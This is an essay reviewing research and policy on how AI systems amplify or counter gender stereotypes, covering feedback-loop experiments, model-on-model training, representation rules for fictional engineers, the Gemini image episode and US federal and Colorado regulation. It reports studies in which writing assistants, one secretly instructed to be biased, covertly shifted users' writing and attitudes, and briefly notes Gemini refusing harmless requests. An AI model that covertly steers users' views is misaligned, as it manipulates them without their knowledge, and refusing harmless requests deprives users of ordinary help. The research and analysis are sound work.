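In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) recreated the whole feedback loop on a small scale. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

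Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer to each and could change their own. Their first answer to each set matters most because they gave it before seeing the program's, so they couldn't have copied it. These first answers were "more sad" 50% of the time before people started working with the program, 56% on average while they worked with it, and 61% in the last block of trials. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow.

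Part of the effect came from what participants believed about their partner. The share of "more sad" answers in the last block reached only 55% when the researchers presented the program as a human, and also 55% when they said the human answers came from a program.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers, with 3% of them switched towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight lean, it gave the answer "more sad" every time. The random answers contained no other pattern to learn, so it always gave the more common one, much as the photo-labelling program probably did with many of its cooks. This kind of loop therefore exaggerates only some biases, and does so most where the program can learn little else.

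Sad faces have little to do with gender roles, so the researchers also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants had to pick which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time at first and 38% after seeing the generated pictures, shown three at a time for a second and a half. A control group that saw abstract patterns barely changed, going from 28% to 27%. The generated pictures shifted participants' choices about a ninth of the way from 32% to the generator's 85%, which is a modest effect, but it took very little exposure.

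### Writing with a biased assistant

People can carry an assistant's stereotypes into their own writing. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for an invented student. The invented students' biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, and others used Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions. A third group used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones.

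The researchers used a program to label each sentence as agentic (describing independence or achievement) or communal (describing warmth or cooperation). They also checked whether the invented student's sex makes up more than 60% of US workers in the suggested job.

| | Writing alone | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic sentences about men | 75% | 68% | 72% |
| Agentic sentences about women | 63% | 64% | 48% |
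| Gap | 12 points | 3 points | 24 points |
| Plans with a stereotyped job | 45% | 39% | 71% |

The biased assistant changed what participants wrote about women but had little effect on what they wrote about men. None of the 42 people who used it reported anything unusual about its suggestions.

The study shows that a strongly biased assistant can pass its bias into people's writing, but not that ordinary chatbots do, because the researchers instructed the model to be biased. When the model wrote career plans by itself, the gap was 34 points with the biased instructions and only 2 with neutral ones. The essays also don't reveal what participants believed, since someone can accept a suggested phrase just to finish a task.

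Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Participants wrote about a public issue while an assistant offered to complete their sentences in a way that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

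In a survey after the task, participants' views had moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who had accepted none of the suggestions, so adopting the assistant's words wasn't the only cause. The suggestions had more effect than the same content shown as fixed text, and most participants weren't aware of the influence.

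Half a point is a large shift for one short task. But the assistant generated arguments for one position on a policy question, and many people may not have held a firm view on it. Text that merely assumes a nurse is a woman contains no argument, and readers already have years of experience with nurses.

### How long does it last?

These experiments, like Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment on image searches, measured people during the task or soon after it. Glickman and Sharot write that nobody yet knows whether the bias their participants learned would last. An effect that fades by the next morning could still influence a hiring decision made that afternoon, but it would change a society only if people encountered the bias repeatedly.

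*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tested whether people keep making a program's mistakes after its advice is removed, as an earlier study had found. Participants classified tissue samples, first with a program that gave wrong advice on one kind of sample and then without advice. A warning about AI error reduced the carry-over of mistakes. However, the second phase was part of the same classification task, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether people would still make the mistakes a week later.

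People also discount advice when they distrust its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could talk Americans out of economic views that most orthodox economists reject. Among the 2,144 participants, the model was less persuasive when the researchers had told people that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. Such distrust protects readers only when they suspect a bias, and Hossain and colleagues' participants did not notice any.

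Outside the laboratory, families, schools, colleagues and the news also influence people. Someone who reads ten stories about male engineers may work with three women engineers. Different systems can also have opposite biases. The image generators in the audits showed almost only male programmers, while most of the software developers Gemini portrayed were women. Someone who used both would get contradictory impressions, and the net effect could be close to zero.

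### Pushing people away from stereotypes

If models can strengthen a stereotype, they can presumably also weaken one. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait is associated with men or women. Participants then repeated the task with new faces and recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers had actually written these recommendations in advance.

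Participants stereotyped somewhat even without advice, and more when the recommendations followed the stereotypes. When the recommendations went against the stereotypes, participants chose typically male traits more often for women than for men. The results were similar when GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person based on the chosen traits.

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice which challenges stereotypes influences people less than advice which follows them. In the second experiment, the bias in people's choices was 46% as large as the bias in the advice when the advice was stereotyped, and 29% when the advice reversed the stereotypes. But this measure includes people's existing stereotyping, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. If their initial bias was about 8.5% as large as the bias in the advice, and both kinds of advice shifted their choices by 37.5%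 of the advice's bias, the results would be exactly 46% and 29%. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people resist advice more when it challenges stereotypes, but it does show that they moved only part of the way toward the advice in both cases.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar benefit from accuracy. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen went right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with a program that was always correct. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures the two programs had influenced them equally.

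The evidence that a neutral chatbot reduces stereotypes is weaker. Hossain and colleagues suggest that theirs may have done so, because the gap between the sexes was smaller when people wrote with it than when they wrote alone. The gap shrank mostly because there were fewer agentic sentences about men, and they found no clear difference between the two groups of writers in the sentences about either sex or in the suggested jobs.

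The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes research in which AI writing tools could counter stereotypes through the language they used. But the research also found signs of a backlash, in which people penalise women who come across as assertive and independent. This suggests that a model can change how a writer describes a woman without changing what readers expect of women.

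### When a mirror slows change

Influence on readers doesn't always make a bias grow. Suppose people think an occupation is 20 points more male than it is, and that everything apart from models would remove a tenth of this error each year. Suppose also that models pull people a tenth of the way towards their own picture each year. Then

next year's error = error − 0.1 × error + 0.1 × (model's error − error)

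The table shows the error after ten years for several invented models.

| What the model does | Error after ten years |
|---|---|
| Matches people's present beliefs, or there is no model | 7.0 points |
| Matches their beliefs of five years ago | 9.8 points |
| Keeps the original 20-point error forever | 11.1 points |
| Makes the present error 1.5 times as large | 12.0 points |
| Makes it twice as large | 20.0 points |
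| Makes it 2.5 times as large | 32.6 points |
| Halves it | 3.9 points |

The first row is the case that defenders of mirroring hope for. A model that exactly matches people's current views doesn't slow society's improvement, because it never pulls people away from what they already think. An out-of-date model slows the improvement, and one that nobody ever updates stops it halfway, because the error can't fall below 10 points. The error grows only if the model exaggerates it more than twofold.

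These thresholds depend on how strong the two pulls are. If models moved people only a fiftieth of the way each year, a model would have to exaggerate people's error more than sixfold to make it grow. No experiment described here measured either pull in ordinary life. The formula also favors models that only mirror society, because it assumes that time spent with a chatbot doesn't replace other ways of learning. If people asked a chatbot about engineers instead of talking to engineers, even a model that mirrored society exactly would slow change.

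### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and models could make false beliefs permanent. In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each user adds to their own evidence.

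The trouble is that users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. They count those beliefs twice, the AI learns the overconfident result, and the users then count it again. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if

number of users × AI's trust in users × users' trust in the AI > 1

Trust here is the weight one side gives to the other's stated confidence, where 1 means it gives that confidence as much weight as its own. With 100 users, the condition holds if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the right answer.

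Above the threshold, the group counts early measurement errors repeatedly, and later evidence can't outweigh them. The loop therefore makes the group more and more confident in whatever error it started with, whether that is a stereotype or its opposite. The threshold may also be harder to pass than it looks, since Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. The users they model never talk to each other or check facts elsewhere, and doing either could break the loop.

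Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in words, with GPT-4.1 Nano playing 100 people with opinions on a disputed question and an authority that broadcast a summary of those opinions. On all four questions, the opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were all copies of one language model, told how far to trust the authority. The result shows how such a system can behave, though real people may be harder to sway.

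To study real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over roughly a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their variety, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If new models learn from people whom older models have already influenced, variety should start to decline faster when a new version arrives. The researchers looked for sudden changes in the trend's slope on the dates when the site changed versions, because most other influences change gradually.

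The trend in variety bent downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test. Over the whole period, however, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two did so clearly.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. One possible reason is that a new version is better at some tasks, so people use it more for those. The measure also records only which ideas people brought up, and two users who mention the same idea may hold opposite views of it. The study gives a reason to look for lock-in, but it doesn't show that models have locked in any belief.

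### Models that learn from models

The second route has clearer experimental support, though only on a small scale. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated generations of models that learn from the outputs of earlier ones. They found that minority groups can lose representation even if the first data set is unbiased, and that developers can counteract this by deliberately choosing representative training examples.

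Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the idea with text. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, each starting from the first 30 or so words of a real one, and trained it on those. They repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they gave the model real biographies it hadn't seen and asked it to choose the right profession from two options. They measured bias as the typical difference between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession.

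This gap was 13.2 points after training on the real biographies and 19.4 after five rounds of training on model-written ones. For nurses, it grew from 9 points to 43, so the model became far better at recognising nurses who were women than nurses who were men. When the researchers kept training on the real biographies instead, the overall gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the increase.

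In other versions of the experiment, the gap did not grow steadily. In one, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, and the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. It probably fell because the model had become worse overall. The model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped to about 25%, which is what guessing among four answers would give, and a model that guesses treats women and men alike. In another version, the researchers returned to an earlier copy of the model before each round of training. The gap jumped to 17.5 points in the first round, then fluctuated and ended at 17.9, which suggests that an initial distortion can persist without compounding.

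The experiment used one very small model and one kind of text, and its tables give no margins of error. Developers also mix model-written text with a lot of human writing, but Proskurina and colleagues left human writing out of the later rounds, except for the opening words.

A simple formula shows why fresh human text helps. Suppose human writing is 10 points away from an even split between women and men, and each new model multiplies the skew of its corpus by c. If a share f of every corpus is new human writing and the rest comes from the previous model, then

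skew of the next model = c × (f × 10 + (1 − f) × skew of the previous model)

If c is 1, each model copies its corpus exactly and the skew stays at 10 points, however much of the text comes from models. If c is 1.2, a corpus written entirely by people gives a skew of 12 points. The skew settles at 15 points if half the text is human, and at 30 if a quarter is. If only a tenth is human, the skew keeps growing until one sex disappears from the text. If c is below 1, as it might be after post-training that weakens a stereotype, the loop reduces the skew.

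This agrees with earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues cite, in which enough human data prevented or reduced the general decline of models trained on their own output. But the human text has to be new as well as plentiful. If developers reuse the same human writing in every corpus, they limit exaggeration but pull each model back towards the past.

The formula also assumes that models don't affect what people write. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote the final versions of their career plans themselves, so the plans would count as human text. But the plans written with the biased assistant contained many of its stereotypes, and a filter that removed every page written by a model would not remove those plans.

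## What would a model that tracks social change require, and who would decide?

Suppose a developer accepts the mirroring view and tries to build a model that changes whenever society does. The developer must first decide which society to follow, because people in Norway, India and the United States may all use the same chatbot. The developer must also decide which years count as the present and whether the model should match facts, beliefs or language usage.

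### An unnamed engineer

A user in the United States asks for a short story about an engineer without specifying the engineer's name or sex. About 15% of US engineers are women. The developer could adopt any of four rules for such requests.

| Rule | Women in 100 stories | What would change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Match today's workforce | 15 | New labour statistics |
| Match common belief | About 31 | New surveys |
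| Balance the sexes | 50 | Nothing |
| Leave gender unstated | None identified | Nothing |

The figure of 31 is only an illustration, taken from the line that Gygax and colleagues fitted to people's estimates for British roles. Matching usage instead would require a count of engineers in published stories, and somebody would have to decide whether to include old novels.

The workforce rule needs a figure for every occupation, country and period, though it sounds the most neutral. A story set in Mumbai or in 1950 needs a different number. Even with the right number, if an occupation is 85% male, most readers will get a story about a man, and someone who asks for ten stories will get no women about 20% of the time (0.85^10 ≈ 0.2).

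Under the belief rule, the model would repeat people's mistakes. If women entered engineering quickly and the public didn't notice, the stories wouldn't change. The surveys would also be expensive, and few countries have them for hundreds of occupations.

Balancing the sexes is simple and treats women and men alike, but it puts women 35 percentage points above their real share among engineers. A reader who learned about the profession from such stories would overestimate how many women work in it. The rule also doesn't track social change, since it would have given the same result in 1970 and would still give it if women became the majority of engineers.

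Leaving gender out avoids giving a false proportion of men and women. This is easy in Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and much harder in Polish or French, where nouns and many other words carry gender. In English, a long story without names or pronouns soon becomes awkward, and calling a named character "they" takes a side on a usage that is still spreading. Even when a text leaves gender out, readers may still picture a man.

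The best rule depends on what the stories are for. Someone who invents 10,000 employees to simulate the labour market needs the workforce rule, while a teacher who wants ten stories for a class may prefer balance. Deery and Bailey make a similar case for correcting outputs by application. A general chatbot has to serve both people, and their requests often don't show what the stories are for, so its developer still needs a default rule.

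### Keeping a model current

The most direct way to make a model follow recent usage is to give recent text more weight in training. In the earlier example of a new term that spreads over 20 years, writers now choose it 95% of the time, but it makes up only 74% of uses in a corpus that grows by 20% a year. If a developer also counts each year's text 1.5 times as heavily as the previous year's, the new term's share rises to about 89%.

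With these weights, the last two years supply 69% of what the model learns from, up from 31%, so it learns less from older text. Recent web text probably also contains more writing by other models. The weights also depend on accurate dates, which Cheng and colleagues found to be unreliable in web archives.

Continued training, in which the developer trains a finished model further on new text, is cheaper and can bring the model's information forward by a year or two. But the model may lose some of its earlier information, so developers usually mix in older material. Neither method by itself makes proportions more accurate. If this year's articles still quote mostly male engineers, even an up-to-date model will learn that pattern.

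With retrieval, the model searches for documents and reads them before it answers. This helps with questions such as "What share of US engineers are women?", because the model can look up the newest figure. It helps little when the model writes a story about an engineer, because even after reading "15%" it must still give the character one sex or leave it unstated.

### Proportions nobody can see in one answer

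A story about an engineer fits the workforce rule, the belief rule and the balance rule equally well, whether the engineer is a man or a woman. The rules differ only in how often each kind of story appears, and no user can check that from a single conversation.

Checking whether a model follows the workforce rule takes many stories. If a model follows the rule exactly and writes women 15% of the time, 100 stories will usually contain between 8 and 22 women, so that many stories can't reliably distinguish it from a model set at 20%. With 1,000 stories, the usual range narrows to between about 13% and 17%.

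Zhao and colleagues could keep their photo-labelling program close to the right proportions because it labelled a whole collection of pictures at once. A chatbot answers one person at a time and normally has no access to its other conversations. A developer could get around this with a small program outside the model that, for each request, randomly chooses "woman" with a probability of 15% and adds the result to the instructions. Over many stories, the proportion of women would be close to 15%.

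The program would need to recognise when the draw doesn't apply, such as when the user has already mentioned the engineer's husband or asked about a real person. If the developer wanted sex, age and ethnicity to be realistic together, it would also need figures for each combination of the three. Drawing each one separately could get every total right and still produce the wrong number of older Hispanic women. Telling the model to be realistic is easier, but Kazemi and colleagues found that an instruction to match a country's demographics did not reliably work.

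Post-training can build a rule into the model. A developer writes down how the model should behave, then rewards answers that comply. This makes the choice explicit and easy to revise, but training can overshoot, as it did with OLMo 7B. A written target of 15% doesn't guarantee an output of 15%, so the developer still has to measure what the model produces.

### Learning the direction of change

All these methods respond to social change only after it has happened. *ProgressGym* (2024), which Qiu wrote with different co-authors than *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examines whether a model could learn how values change and so avoid locking in today's moral mistakes. Slavery was once widely accepted, and a model trained on the values of that time would have helped to defend it. Present values may also contain errors that people will recognise only later.

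The project collected historical text from the 13th to the 21st century and used it to train 18 models, each representing one century. It sets three tasks for new training methods: following values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and accounting for the influence that models and people have on each other. Only the first fits the mirroring view. A model that acted on a successful prediction would change before society did.

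The simplest kind of prediction continues a straight line:

next value = present value + (present value − previous value)

If support for some norm rose from 40% to 55% between two periods, the formula predicts 70% for the next one. Three periods after that it predicts 115%, which is impossible, so any serious method needs a better curve. The main objection would apply to any curve, because the way values have been changing doesn't show how they should change. In the early 20th century, a growing number of US states passed laws for the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit. A model that extended that trend would have recommended more forced sterilisation.

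To call the long decline of slavery and torture progress and the sterilisation laws a wrong turn, we need a moral standard that the trend didn't supply. We would need it even if, as a defender could reply, nine centuries of text smooth out episodes like those laws and the long decline is evidence of moral progress. The surviving text is also a poor sample of past opinion, because for most of those centuries few people could write. I think the approach is more useful as a warning against treating present values as final than as a way to choose new ones.

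### Google's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms when users asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature and began to restore that ability in August.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for pictures of a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

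This is the best example for people who distrust correction. Google adjusted Gemini's outputs towards what it thought users should see, and the result misrepresented history. The default was sensible when a request for a dog walker left the person's details open, but it produced false results when Gemini applied it to the German army. The failure shows that a correction needs to account for what the request already specifies. The uncorrected outputs might not have been accurate either, since the generators in *Newer Is Not Fairer* showed almost only male programmers.

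### What developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they train their models on. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, tells models to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users towards an agenda of their own. On matters of opinion, the model should be able to present the different sides. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people across political divides. It asks for balanced information and neutral terms on contested questions, but also for plain statements where the evidence is clear.

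The two documents differ more on moral change. OpenAI's rules on objectivity mainly govern how a model presents other people's views. Anthropic's constitution also treats ethics as an open field of inquiry and expresses the hope that the model's own moral understanding can grow. In principle, this allows a model to hold moral views that most people don't yet share, which the mirroring view rules out.

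Neither set of principles specifies what share of invented engineers should be women, because inventing a character isn't a contested political question or a claim that most engineers are men or women. Both companies have asked the public for views but decided themselves how to use them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a model. In 2025, OpenAI compared its principles with the opinions of about 1,000 people from several countries.

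### Federal purchasing

The US government has set some rules of its own, at first only for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

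The order cites the Gemini episode as a reason, without naming Google. It attributes the episode to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan described an oversight. It also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, which comes close to describing the case of the fictional engineer. A model that gave a false share of women among engineers when asked would break the first principle. Asking for a story isn't asking for facts, so the second principle would have to cover that case. A developer who secretly trained a model to make half of all fictional engineers women might break that principle, but disclosing the rule might avoid the violation.

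The neutrality principle is worded to cover intentional choices. It doesn't obviously apply to a model that portrays 78% of engineers as women, or 3%, because of an accident of training. The order therefore gives developers a reason to avoid deliberate corrections, but much less reason to find and fix unintended distortions.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, put the order into practice that December with the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. They must ask sellers for a way to report biased answers and for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. They may also ask for system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), bias test results, and details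 of any changes made to obey another government's rules. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets sellers evaluate themselves and barely examines existing contracts. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause that required "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the stricter June version requires contractors to ensure compliance. It no longer mentions DEI by name, but it lists the places where a slant could enter, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts, so it covers nearly every method of correction described above.

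Under this draft, the government could test a contractor's model at any time with its own benchmarks, and would have to reveal the benchmarks only if it used the results against the contractor. Secret tests make it harder for a company to train a model just to pass. They also prevent the company from knowing what share of women among fictional engineers, if any, the government would call unbiased. ACT (2026), a technology industry group, warned that companies could lose contracts arbitrarily. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups asked the agency to remove the requirements because they are ill-defined.

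### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's lawmakers started from the opposite concern. Their 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that companies that made or used such systems had a duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Companies that used them also had to assess the risks in advance, tell people about the system and explain its decisions.

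The law didn't stop a model from writing short stories about male engineers, but an employer who used the same model to rank applicants for an engineering job would have had to guard against its rankings putting women at a disadvantage. Touileb and colleagues drew the same distinction about Norwegian nurses.

In December 2025, a second order by President Trump, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), singled out the law. It argued that a ban on differential impact might force models "to produce false results". The order set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had the same deadline to explain when federal law overrides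 those state laws.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, and because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The exemption does treat some discrimination differently from the rest, and a supporter of the law would have to defend that difference on moral grounds rather than as a matter of accuracy.

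No court ruled on these arguments before Colorado replaced the law in May. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the advance assessments and the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and relies on the state's existing discrimination law. People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Other states have taken different approaches, as Arnold & Porter report. Texas requires proof of intent, which would exclude most bias that a model picks up from its training text, while Connecticut lets courts count a company's bias testing in its favour.

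### Accuracy as a legal standard

The Commerce Department missed its March deadline. It had still published no list when the government joined the lawsuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, and it was still a proposal at the end of August. The proposal would apply to the private market, where the July 2025 order had said the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work.

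The FTC reasons from what users expect. Companies have presented their systems as tools that try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers answers towards another goal may be deceiving its customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits don't count as deception, though misleading claims about how often they happen might. Companies can avoid liability by telling users about their aims, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Obeying a state law would not excuse a company for hiding changes to its answers. Even Colorado's narrower law raises many of the same concerns for the FTC, because developers might alter outputs to avoid being sued.

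Supporters make a good argument that users can't detect a changed proportion from one answer, so they depend on the developer to disclose it. The FTC (2026) also objects that states impose a patchwork of rules. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes President Trump's adviser David Sacks, who wrote that no law should make a model change truthful output for the sake of DEI.

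Critics dispute both the FTC's authority and its picture of how models work. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. EPIC (2026) rejects the suggestion that a company could deceive consumers by complying with state AI laws. ZwillGen, a law firm, contends in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the draft misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, denies in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

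Each side is right about some cases. If 15% of engineers are women, a developer who changes a model's answer from 15% to 50% makes it false, but one who raises the share of women in its portrayals of engineers from 3% to 15% makes them more accurate, whatever the developer's motive. For a system that ranks applicants or borrowers, whether a correction improves accuracy depends on whether the data measure what the employer or lender cares about, and Friedler and colleagues showed that the data alone can't establish this. A rule against altering truthful outputs therefore works only after someone has checked that the original output was true and stated the baseline used to judge it.
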